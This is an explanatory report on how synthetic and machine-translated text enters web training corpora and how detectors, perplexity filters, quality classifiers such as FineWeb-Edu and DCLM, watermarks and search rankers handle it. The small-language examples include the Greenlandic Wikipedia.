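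log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ over points Σ over v of p₁(v) × ln p₂(v)

The baseline is roughly how surprising the text would be to one model if the other had chosen the tokens. An odd subject raises both the log perplexity and the baseline, so their ratio changes little. A text with a log perplexity of 2.2 and a baseline of 3.0 scores 0.73. Human texts average about 1, and Hans and colleagues classified texts below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

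In tests by Hans and colleagues on news, fiction and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of the human ones. It does badly on human texts that models have more or less memorised. Three of 11 famous texts scored below the threshold, which marks a text as machine-written, and the United States Constitution scored 0.76. The researchers note that flagging memorised texts might be acceptable when checking for plagiarism but undesirable when removing synthetic text from a training corpus.

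### What happened on web pages

Binoculars did much worse on Common Crawl. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of synthetic pages it caught, was only 4.6 percent, compared with between 34 and 73 percent in benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues also calculated Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags synthetic and human pages equally often. For Binoculars it lay between −0.06 and 0.04, depending on the kind of page, so its flags barely helped to distinguish synthetic pages from human ones.

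These estimates describe the period before 2022, when there was hardly any synthetic text to detect, so Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model to infer the sensitivity from the benchmarks and the pattern of flags across all the crawls. The shift they estimated for later crawls would raise the sensitivity from 4.6 percent to about 18 percent. So Binoculars probably detects some of the synthetic pages in recent crawls, but it misses most of them.

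A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls. That is more than the roughly 3 percent of human pages it flags by mistake, but far less than one would expect if both detectors worked well.

Visokay and colleagues don't establish why the benchmarks were so misleading. People edit much of what chatbots write for them, and Binoculars often misses text with mixed authorship. It flagged 34 percent of texts that people had written with a model, while Open Pangram flagged 94 percent. Newer models may also write less predictably than those in the benchmarks. A fixed threshold may discard some of the information in the scores, information that He and Govindan used when they pooled the pages of each site.

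This result weakens the case that perplexity filters strongly favour synthetic pages. If a method designed to separate human from machine text by predictability can barely do so on the web, raw perplexity is unlikely to do much better. Model-written web pages are probably less distinctive than model-written news articles, so a filter would give them less of an advantage. For the same reason, developers can't expect a perplexity score to remove them.

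### Wikipedia as the reference

Wenzek and colleagues trained their published models on Wikipedia text from 2019 or earlier, so these models are still a clean, though ageing, reference for the large languages. The group also released the code for training new models, but anyone who runs it on a current copy of Wikipedia will include the synthetic text that editors have added since.

Visokay and colleagues report that Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff documented a rise in AI-generated content among new English Wikipedia articles in 2024. Brooks and colleagues used GPTZero and Binoculars, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1 percent of older articles. They did not correct for synthetic articles that the detectors missed, so their figures are a lower bound. The figures also cover only new articles and leave out any chatbot text that editors pasted into old ones.

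A modest amount of synthetic text in the reference would change the scores very little. Suppose that "crucial" follows "plays a" 2 percent of the time in the old Wikipedia and 6 percent of the time in a new one. The word's negative log probability falls from 3.9 to 2.8, which lowers the average over a 100-token paragraph by 0.011 and the perplexity by about 1 percent. Synthetic text would have to change the probabilities of very many phrases before many pages moved from one third to another. For now, the predictability of model output probably matters more than synthetic text in Wikipedia.

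### Cutting both ends of the range

If low perplexity can be a sign of synthetic text, an obvious remedy is to discard the most predictable pages along with the least predictable. Some developers already remove both extremes for other reasons. In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) filtered training examples for a code-completion model. They dropped the 5 percent with the lowest perplexity because they thought the model had already mastered them, and the 5 percent with the highest because they thought those were more likely to contain errors.

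A cut of that size would remove little synthetic text from a web crawl. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages, 240 of them synthetic, and the filter removes the 50 most predictable and the 50 least predictable. In the best case, the 50 most predictable are all synthetic and the 50 least predictable are all human, so the synthetic share falls from 24 percent to 21 percent (190 of 900 pages). In practice, some of the most predictable pages would be human, so the reduction would be smaller.

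A deeper cut would also remove more human writing. The errors Binoculars makes suggest which pages would be lost, although its score is not the same as perplexity. On English pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of .gov pages and 4.9 percent of .edu pages, compared with 3.0 percent of .com pages. It also flagged 6.9 percent of the shortest pages and 1.3 percent of the longest. The cut would therefore remove human pages most often from government and university sites, which have the least synthetic text.

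Another version of the two-sided filter trains a small neural model on the corpus itself and discards the pages whose perplexity is farthest from the median. A further weakness of this version is that the median depends on what the corpus contains. Suppose human pages have perplexities around 9 and synthetic pages around 3. While most pages are human, the median is close to 9 and the filter discards synthetic pages as outliers. Once most pages are synthetic, the median falls to about 3 and the filter begins to discard human pages. The small model would also have trained on more synthetic text, which would lower the perplexity of synthetic pages even further.

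### Filtering by word frequencies

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, avoid perplexity altogether. Their filter uses only how common each token is in the corpus, which they call its prior, and ignores the words around it. For each document it calculates two numbers:

mean prior = average of ln p(token)

spread = standard deviation of p(token)

Ordinary prose mixes very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer ones that carry the meaning, and the balance is fairly stable within a language. The filter describes this balance in each document with a few numbers, finds the median of each number across the corpus, and discards the documents farthest from those medians.

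Suppose "the", "plumber", "is" and "late" have priors of 5, 0.001, 1 and 0.01 percent. The sentence "the plumber is late" then has a mean log prior (natural log) of −7.1, and its priors have a standard deviation of 0.021. A list of four nouns that are all as rare as "plumber" has a mean log prior of −11.5 and a standard deviation of zero, so it stands out on both measures.

The method took a quarter of an hour to process a corpus of 6 billion tokens, while a perplexity filter took 216 hours of graphics processor time. Models trained on the resulting data also had the best average score across 20 tests. When Seo and colleagues had each method discard a tenth of a sample, the perplexity filter also discarded nearly half of the documents discarded for an unusual mean prior.

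This filter doesn't reward predictability as such, so it should give synthetic text less of an advantage than CCNet does. But it gives no protection against synthetic text, because fluent chatbot prose has roughly the usual balance of common and rare words, and the filter ignores word order. What counts as normal also depends on the corpus. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text to an English collection, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise when it amounted to 1 percent of the English text, but began to accept it once the proportion passed 20 percent. As synthetic pages multiplied, any habits of wording that distinguish them would become normal in the same way.

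## FineWeb and the classifiers that choose training pages

Many developers now choose training pages with quality classifiers, alongside or instead of perplexity filters. Two widely used classifiers get much of their definition of a good page from language models. The FineWeb-Edu classifier was trained on grades that a chatbot gave to web pages, and the DCLM classifier was trained partly on answers that language models wrote.

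Models trained on the pages these classifiers choose do better on knowledge tests. But the classifiers also respond to style, and a page is more likely to pass after a language model has rewritten it. It is uncertain whether this raises the synthetic share of a real training corpus.

### Llama's grades and FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb is a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using simple rules to remove bad pages. FineWeb-Edu is the subset that a classifier rated as educational.

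Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 pages sampled at random from a crawl of early 2024. They instructed Llama to grade each page from 0 to 5, adding one point at a time. A page earns the first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and the third if it suits teaching and introduces ideas from a school curriculum. The fourth point depends partly on "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth partly on a style that is easy to follow. Accuracy does not appear in any of the five criteria. The team aimed the scale at schoolchildren so that Llama would not favour research abstracts.

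Llama is too slow to grade trillions of tokens, so the team trained a much smaller model to imitate it. An existing program, an embedding model, turns the text of a page into a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. The team then used 410,000 of Llama's grades to find the weights in a linear formula:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The FineWeb team rounded the classifier's score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more, so a page with 2.6 passed but one with 2.4 did not. On the remaining 50,000 graded pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82 percent. F1 combines the share of pages accepted by the classifier that Llama had scored 3 or more with the share of Llama's 3-or-more pages that the classifier accepted. If Llama and the classifier both overrated a page, the test counted that as a success.

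Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of graphics processor time. A cut-off score of 3 removed 92 percent of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the longer web report by the same team, reports that stricter cut-offs improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but worsened them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense, so the team chose 3 as a compromise.

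### Chatbot answers and the DCLM classifier

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) started from all the Common Crawl data from before 2023, about 200 billion documents. ChatGPT had been out for only a month at that cutoff, so the pool contained very little chatbot text. A language model still influenced which documents were selected, through the examples used to train the classifier.

The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that language models generated, and from popular answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. The bad examples were random web pages, which nobody had judged to be bad. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this training set makes question-and-answer text the standard of quality, whereas earlier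 classifiers had used Wikipedia or books.

The classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. If it has equally many good and random examples, the best score it can give a text is

score = g / (g + r)

where g is how common such text is among the good examples and r is how common it is among the random pages. Text that is eight times as common among the good examples scores 8/9, or 0.89. A well-written page scores close to zero if pages like it are common on the web and rare in OpenHermes and on the Reddit forum. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same kinds of examples and found that many of the pages to which it gave a 0 percent chance of being high quality were well formed and informative.

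As chatbot answers spread on the web, they become more common among the random pages too, which should lower their scores under the formula. If r quadruples in the example above, the score falls from 0.89 to 8/12, or 0.67. A classifier retrained on a recent crawl would therefore favor chatbot style less than the 2024 version does. Developers do retrain the classifier; for example, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a test of the same good examples with random pages from its own corpus.

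IBM took the approach further with *GneissWeb* (2025), for which Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote 190,000 of the good examples, including textbooks, blog posts and stories. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger version of Mixtral had graded high for educational value, and the bad examples were pages it had graded low. No person judged any of these examples, whereas Reddit users had voted for some of those used to train the DCLM classifier.

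### 192 models and the phrases of ChatGPT

Recent crawls contain more synthetic text, which might make them worse training data. In 2024 Hugging Face compared 96 crawls by training two models on each, using a different random sample of 27 billion tokens for each model. Each model had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and training all 192 took over 60,000 hours of graphics processor time. The samples came from pages that had been through only basic filtering and duplicate removal, so the educational classifier did not affect the comparison.

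The last few crawls did well. The FineWeb team wondered whether synthetic text was the reason, so they counted how often seven words and phrases common in ChatGPT's writing appeared, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until the spring 2023 crawl, then rose steeply.

This is decent evidence that the synthetic text on the web of early 2024 did not greatly harm small models. Hugging Face claims no more than that, and leaves open whether the same would hold for much larger training runs. The test can't show that synthetic text helped, because whatever made some crawls do far worse than others could also have improved the results for the latest crawls. The team looked at the most common web addresses and at leaked test questions but found no conclusive explanation for those differences.

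The share of synthetic text was also low. Visokay and colleagues' estimated growth rates imply that about 7 percent of pages contained synthetic text in spring 2024, and somewhat more in English, the only language in FineWeb. That would be around 2 billion of the 27 billion tokens. By August 2026 the share among English-only pages was 32.8 percent. Each model also went through only one round of training, while model collapse builds up over several.

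Later work with larger models has compared datasets instead of crawls. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of several large datasets, and found that their own selection from FineWeb gave better results than FineWeb as a whole. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the average gap across 11 tests was 2.73 percentage points. Both datasets mix crawls from many years, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of synthetic text. A direct test would train one model on a recent crawl and another on the same crawl with its synthetic pages replaced by human ones.

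### How far style moves the score

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite each in the style of a Wikipedia article while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and with two similar ones derived from Nvidia's work:

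| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, slightly higher than the one in its detailed results. Either figure is large compared with the roughly 8 percent of FineWeb that the classifier normally accepts. If every page were rewritten this way, about 14 percent would pass. In a further test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

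Some of the increase may be deserved. Llama's instructions reward coherent text without advertising, and putting a muddled page in order makes it more useful for teaching. Qwen may also have added or lost information in some of the rewrites. Because Qwen did all the rewriting, the experiment can't separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from the effect of Qwen's. This matters little for the makeup of a training corpus, since in either case the increase came from passing the page through a model.

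Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace much of the problem to the grades the classifier learned from. They had master's students grade 100 pages, three students to a page, using the same instructions as Llama. The students' grades were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version. But the researchers had picked pages whose classifier score changed most after rewriting, and took equal numbers from each of Llama's grades. High grades are rare on the web, so this sample contained unusually many of them, and some were high only because Llama made a mistake. Students would have graded such a sample lower than Llama even if Llama were right on average, so the gap on ordinary pages is probably smaller.

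A second result comes from a corpus with no web pages in it. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers that language models generated, mostly from Wikipedia articles. As a check on quality, its developers ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from each of six corpora. The averages have margins of error between 0.12 and 0.16:

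| Corpus | Average score |
|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2.23 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.72 |
| FineWiki, from Wikipedia | 1.64 |
| Common Corpus | 1.49 |
| FinePDFs | 1.34 |
| FineWeb | 1.21 |

Text that models generated from Wikipedia scored 0.59 points higher than Wikipedia. The developers present this as independent confirmation that SYNTH is educational, but it is not very independent, since the classifier was trained on a chatbot's grades and chatbots wrote the corpus. Style may not explain the whole gap, though, because the two corpora cover different articles. Most of SYNTH comes from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as especially important, while FineWiki includes many minor ones, and an article on photosynthesis is more useful in a school than one on a railway station. The figures are also averages, all below the cut-off of 3, so they don't show how many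 documents from each corpus would pass.

As a rough estimate, if the classifier accepts 14 percent of synthetic pages and 8 percent of human ones, a crawl that is 24 percent synthetic yields a selection that is 36 percent synthetic. But subject matter has the opposite effect. When Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, they found that the classifier strongly favoured education and history over business, entertainment, travel and real estate. Few of the synthetic pages for plumbers and clinics would reach a score of 3, even if written in the style of an encyclopedia. The synthetic share of FineWeb-Edu could therefore be higher or lower than that of FineWeb. None of these studies settled the question by running a good detector on pages from both, taken from the same recent crawl.

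Generated text seems to have an advantage only if it is fluent. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports a test on generated nonsense pages that Common Crawl had archived. A reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, which uses rules and no educational classifier, kept 3.0 percent of them, compared with 8.7 percent of pages from the raw crawl. Most pages in the raw crawl fail because they aren't in English, so the gap is wider for English pages. Reproductions of C4 and DCLM kept 6.1 and 5.9 percent of the nonsense. DCLM kept an even smaller share of the ordinary pages, so incoherent text doesn't always do worse than the average page.

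### Test questions that rise to the top

A classifier that prefers explained answers to questions will also prefer exam questions, which makes it harder to judge the classifier by test scores. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 test questions with their solutions among 99,965 pages from FineWeb and had four classifiers rank all 100,000 documents. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions).

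The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent. If such questions have leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps only the top 5 percent makes them about 20 times as common in the corpus as they were in the crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. The team's own classifier didn't noticeably favour them. Like the FineWeb-Edu classifier, it was trained on a Llama model's grades, but these were for accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness. The choice of grading criteria therefore affects how much a classifier favours benchmark questions.

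Thirty-five questions are a small sample, but Godey and colleagues also found signs of the effect in real training data. They searched the data for two generations of OLMo, the model family that includes Olmo 3, for the exact wording of MMLU questions. They found 1 percent of the questions in the first generation's data and 24 percent in the second's, which included pages chosen by the DCLM classifier. Some of the matches are coincidental, because wordings such as "Which of the following statements is true?" are common.

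It is less clear how much the leaks raised scores. All ten models the team tested scored higher on the questions with a match, by 3.8 to 8.5 percentage points. But most of them were trained on other data, so the matched questions may be easier or may have leaked into many corpora.

### The defence from benchmark scores

Developers can answer that they want a capable model, and any corpus that produces one is good, whoever wrote or graded it. Human opinion may also be a poor guide. Li and colleagues found that people's quality judgments were of only limited use in selecting good training data, and Hugging Face doubts that people can always judge a document's quality by looking at it.

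In models with 1.7 billion parameters, filtering FineWeb down to FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 64 percent on MMLU, close to the 66 percent of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. Leaked questions may account for part of the gains on MMLU, but scores on other tests improved too. Li and colleagues' pool of pages dates from before 2023, so their result also shows that a classifier trained on chatbot answers can help choose among pages that people wrote.

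SYNTH argues for training on the synthetic text itself. Its developers trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data, which was SYNTH, Wikipedia or web documents. They then gave the Wikipedia and web models some extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model scored 42.2 percent on 22 multiple-choice tests, compared with 26.1 and 25.1 percent for the other two. On eight tests with open answers, it scored 24.3 percent, compared with 10.2 and 13.5 percent.

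With four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so the other two models had learned almost nothing that the multiple-choice tests could detect. SYNTH contains multiple-choice questions as well as a great many answers, and it is no surprise that a small model learns to take tests from it faster. A further experiment showed a cost that the test averages conceal. The developers asked a larger SYNTH model to describe various subjects and checked its claims against Wikipedia:

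| | SYNTH model | Web-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, subjects in SYNTH's source articles | 20% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, other subjects | 67% | 7% |
| Correct claims when it answered, subjects in the source articles | 82% | 83% |
| Correct claims when it answered, other subjects | 62% | 81% |

The share of correct claims excludes those that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted. The SYNTH model had learned to decline rather than invent an answer, which is better. But it had little knowledge beyond the articles its corpus came from, while the web-trained model, which used about the same amount of computation per token, was nearly as accurate on the other subjects.

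The strength of the developers' defence depends on tests they chose themselves. Penedo and colleagues picked eight existing multiple-choice benchmarks on three criteria: scores had to vary little between training runs on different samples of the same data, rise steadily during training, and be above chance for a small model. These criteria are sensible for a measuring instrument, but none concerns what people use language models for. A test of whether a model can write a good letter would probably fail all three. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation closer to actual use might be more reliable.

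They also measured something that the benchmarks miss, which is how well models trained on each corpus predict different kinds of writing. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Writing | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |
| Tweets in white American English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
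| Wikipedia on fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 |

The educational filter made the model better at mathematics and science but much worse at everyday writing, most of all at African American English. A developer can make up for this by adding other sources, and the team never meant FineWeb-Edu to represent all writing. But the loss did not show up in the eight benchmarks, on which FineWeb-Edu had the best average score of the open web datasets compared.

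To avoid this specialisation, Godey and colleagues used their general quality classifier to choose French and English pages, then trained models with up to 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Their models did worse on the benchmarks than most others of similar size. But when the team compared how well models continue ordinary texts, the versions trained mainly on the filtered pages tended to do better. The two tests thus favoured different training data, although the team admits that some of its technical choices may also have lowered the benchmark scores.

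The writing comparison also has a weakness, because the language model that judged it may well favor the same kinds of text as the Llama model whose grades shaped the filter. Hugging Face considers human ratings the most reliable measure of how a model performs in real use, but it didn't collect any for FineWeb because they are expensive and slow to collect.

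## Small languages: machine translation as an earlier loss of the reference

An archive from before 2022 is a reasonably clean reference for English, but not for many smaller languages. Free translation programs have been online since 1997, and by the late 2010s site owners had used them to fill much of the web in some languages. Counts of synthetic text usually leave out these translations because chatbots didn't write them. But no person wrote them either, so they spoil a human reference in much the same way as chatbot text does.

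### Sentences that appear in many languages

Paying people to translate a page into eight languages is expensive, but machine translation costs almost nothing. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for sentences that appear in many languages, as a sign of machine translation.

They started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots, captured between December 2017 and February 2020. A program called LASER had turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which are similar for sentences with the same meaning, whatever the language. Sentences with close enough numbers became pairs. Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs that had a sentence in common. If "hello" forms one pair with the Spanish "hola" and another with the Portuguese "olá", the three become one group. After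 removing duplicates, the team had 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups, covering 90 languages:

| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Average translation quality score | Average length in English (characters) | English sentences on conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5 to 7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
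| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

Of the sentences in the collection, 57.1 percent belong to groups that span three or more languages. The collection includes only sentences with at least one translation, so this figure is not the share of the web that is machine-translated, though readers often take it for that. In the same crawls, only 9.4 percent of distinct English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones had any translation. The 57.1 percent also includes the originals. If each of these groups contains one original, the translations in them make up about 44 percent of the collection, and people wrote some of those.

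The quality scores come from CometQE, a program trained on human ratings of translations. The scores fell as the groups grew in all eight translation directions tested, and the pattern held for sentences of similar length. This is good evidence that programs produced most of the translations in the larger groups. But the test covered only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, where CometQE is most reliable, so applying the conclusion to small languages is an extrapolation.

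Sentences in the collection's ten smallest languages belonged to sets of translations spanning 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation produced most of the translated text in small languages and a large part of all the text in them. The second claim is less certain, because they knew the total number of sentences for only 54 of the 90 languages and could not calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest.

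The method may also exaggerate the amount of machine translation. LASER scored machine translations about 2.8 points higher for similarity than human translations of the same texts, so ccMatrix probably picked them up more readily. But LASER also misses more translations in small languages. ParaCrawl's developers, who built another collection of translated text, told the team that simple rules to filter out text from common translation plug-ins removed most of what they had gathered in small languages that popular translators support.

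The topics are skewed too. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share on conversation and opinion nearly doubled from the smallest groups to the largest. When the team looked up 100 of these sentences online, most came from articles that took little knowledge or effort to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so someone probably wrote the articles in English to earn advertising money and then machine-translated them into many languages to earn more. A word list or language model built from web text in a small language would therefore reflect a lot of this advice, as well as any errors in grammar. A perplexity filter might not help, since the English sentences in the larger groups were also more predictable.

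### Google's hidden mark of 2011

Google's researchers had described the problem years earlier. Translation systems learned from pairs of web pages with the same content in two languages, and a system trained on its own published output would relearn its own mistakes. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched the source code of such pages for plug-ins that translate a site automatically. Pages with these plug-ins supplied 50.6 percent of the text that paired Tagalog with English, 44.5 percent for Hindi and 41.9 percent for Galician. These are again shares of translated text, and their shares of all writing in those languages may be much lower.

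Their remedy was to mark the system's translations so that Google could recognise them later. Most sentences have several acceptable translations, and the system generated 100 candidates for each sentence. A secret formula turned every candidate into a string of ones and zeros that looked random but was always the same for the same words. The system then ranked candidates with many ones higher, if they were nearly as good as the best translation.

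In unmarked text, about half the digits are ones. If the sentences on an unmarked page give 200 digits, 120 or more of them will be ones only about 0.3 percent of the time, so a count of 120 is strong evidence of the mark. Venugopal and colleagues flagged a document if its count had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring in unmarked text.

Marking the text reduced translation quality very slightly, and the test recognised 85 percent of marked French text and over 90 percent of marked Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. But changing one word in a sentence changes its whole string. To make the mark survive editing, the team tried applying the formula to every run of three to five words. This version recognised 77 percent of marked French text and wrongly flagged 3.5 to 7.5 percent of unmarked text, depending on the language.

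A developer can detect only marks whose secret formula it knows, and the same limit applies to many current schemes for marking chatbot output. Suppose Google collects 1,000 pages in Tagalog, 500 of them machine-translated, and tests them for its own mark. The test removes 80 percent of the pages Google's system translated and mistakenly removes 5 percent of all the others. If Google's system translated all 500, the machine-translated share falls from 50 to 17 percent. If a competitor's system translated half of the 500, the share falls only to 38 percent. The test also can't identify pages that were machine-translated before the mark existed.

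Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering out sentences that appear in many languages, which works on old pages and on any company's output. But the filter would miss text that a chatbot writes directly in one language, and it could discard works that people have carefully translated into many languages, such as the Bible.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), which records the Wikimedia Language Committee's decision, a committee member counted only one or two Greenlandic contributors to the site in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Eurac Research's *Greenland* explains that people who did not speak the language had filled much of the site using translation programs, at first experimental translators for Greenlandic and later others, including Google Translate.

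The articles contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. A single Greenlandic word can join many parts and express what takes a sentence in English, so a program can easily assemble a word that means nothing. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't read it. The site's one active administrator, who had academic training in the language, had to watch for such text and delete it.

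In September 2025 the committee agreed to close the edition and move what was left to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions. Its reasons included the risk of harm to the language, the lack of a community, and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland towards the project. So the machine text was not the only cause, and more editors might have been able to keep it under control.

The amount of human text around machine-translated text also matters. A thousand machine-translated articles would make up about 0.01 percent of the English Wikipedia, but 83 percent of an edition with only 200 human-written articles.

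Developers tend to trust Wikipedia, and in a small language it may be one of the few sizeable collections of text they can find. When a translation program outputs a made-up word and a well-meaning volunteer publishes it on Wikipedia, a developer may collect the page as an example of Greenlandic, and the next program can learn the word. If the filter CCNet used a Wikipedia like the Greenlandic one as its reference, it would favour pages from the same translation programs and might rank a fluent speaker's page below them.

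Nobody seems to have traced a single Greenlandic error through this whole loop, so the size of the effect is unknown. Closing the edition prevents new articles of this kind, but the old ones remain in any corpus that already includes them.

### Detectors outside English

Detectors are of little help in finding synthetic text in small languages. On a benchmark of synthetic texts in languages other than English, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 36.3 percent, Binoculars 15.1 percent, and a third open detector 0.5 percent. The commercial Pangram 4 caught 70.8 percent of the texts used to test Open Pangram, so much of the problem is with the open detectors rather than the difficulty of the texts.

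Even these figures are of little use for small languages. The benchmark includes Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, but not French or Spanish, and its synthetic texts come from models of about 2023. In the team's Common Crawl sample, 55.5 percent of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the validation sets covered. The team therefore used a single threshold for all languages other than English, and they warn against applying the 36.3 percent figure to any one of those languages.

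Suppose Open Pangram flags 5 percent of the pages in a language that no benchmark covers, and its false-positive rate there is 1 percent. The estimated prevalence then depends almost entirely on a sensitivity that nobody has measured:

| Assumed sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 70% | 6% |
| 36.3% | 11% |
| 10% | 44% |

Control crawls from before 2022 contain almost no chatbot text, but in small languages they may contain a great deal of machine translation. If the detector flags some of those pages, they count as false alarms, and the correction removes a similar share from later crawls. The estimate that 17 percent of pages without English contained synthetic text in August 2026 therefore probably leaves out most of the older machine translation.

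Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the control pages, which suggests that it doesn't detect older machine translation either, although few of those pages can have been in very small languages. A developer who used it to collect human-written text in such a language could end up with many machine-translated pages.

### Synthetic text for Indian languages

Excluding all machine text would leave very little training data for some languages. Manoj and colleagues point out that Indian languages together make up less than 1 percent of Common Crawl, and that Hindi is not among its 20 most common languages, although it is the third most spoken in the world. Sangraha, a large collection, has 251 billion tokens for 22 Indian languages, while English corpora have 5 to 15 trillion. Developers can repeat a small corpus during training, but earlier research the team cites found that performance suffers after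 about four passes.

The team produced most of their 540 billion synthetic tokens by giving a language model a web document, usually in English, and having it write something based on the document in an Indian language, such as a textbook section or a story. They also translated Cosmopedia, an English collection that another language model had written. Human annotators had first compared several models in each language. They preferred models that wrote directly in the language for Hindi, but for Kannada they preferred one that wrote in English and then translated its own text.

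The team then trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch and reports that those trained on synthetic text kept improving and closely matched the one trained on real text. This supports using synthetic data where human text is scarce, at least for small models. But matching a model trained on real text means less if that text comes from the web, which has contained machine-translated Hindi since at least 2011. The team's automatic quality check is weak evidence that the writing is good, because its classifier was trained on labels from Google's Gemini.

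The result may not hold for Greenlandic. Each of the ten Indian languages has tens of millions of speakers, and the annotators could choose among several models that already wrote their language. Doing the same in Greenlandic would require a model that writes it well and readers who can check the output. The programs behind the Wikipedia articles clearly weren't good enough, though newer models may be. Paying a few speakers to check samples would still cost far less than paying people to write billions of words, so synthetic text may be the only affordable way to build a large corpus in a language with so few speakers.

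## Search rankers, automated judges and test sets in a mixed collection

Programs similar to the quality filters that select training text also choose text for readers, as when a search engine ranks pages or a chatbot recommends one of two products. In several experiments, such programs favored model-written text over human text with the same content. In search, this bias depends heavily on how developers trained the ranker, and some rankers favor human text. Synthetic text also affects test sets. If the supposedly human examples in a test include synthetic text, a model scores higher for resembling other models.

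### Rewrites that rank above their originals

A neural retriever turns a query and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. Older methods such as BM25 count the words that a query and a passage share and give rare words more weight.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, compared the two approaches on 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage, and put the originals and the rewrites into one collection. Each human passage then competed with a copy that had the same meaning. The table gives the share of queries for which a relevant passage of each kind came first:

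| Ranker | Abstracts, human first | Abstracts, rewrite first | Wikipedia, human first | Wikipedia, rewrite first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| BERM | 16.3% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
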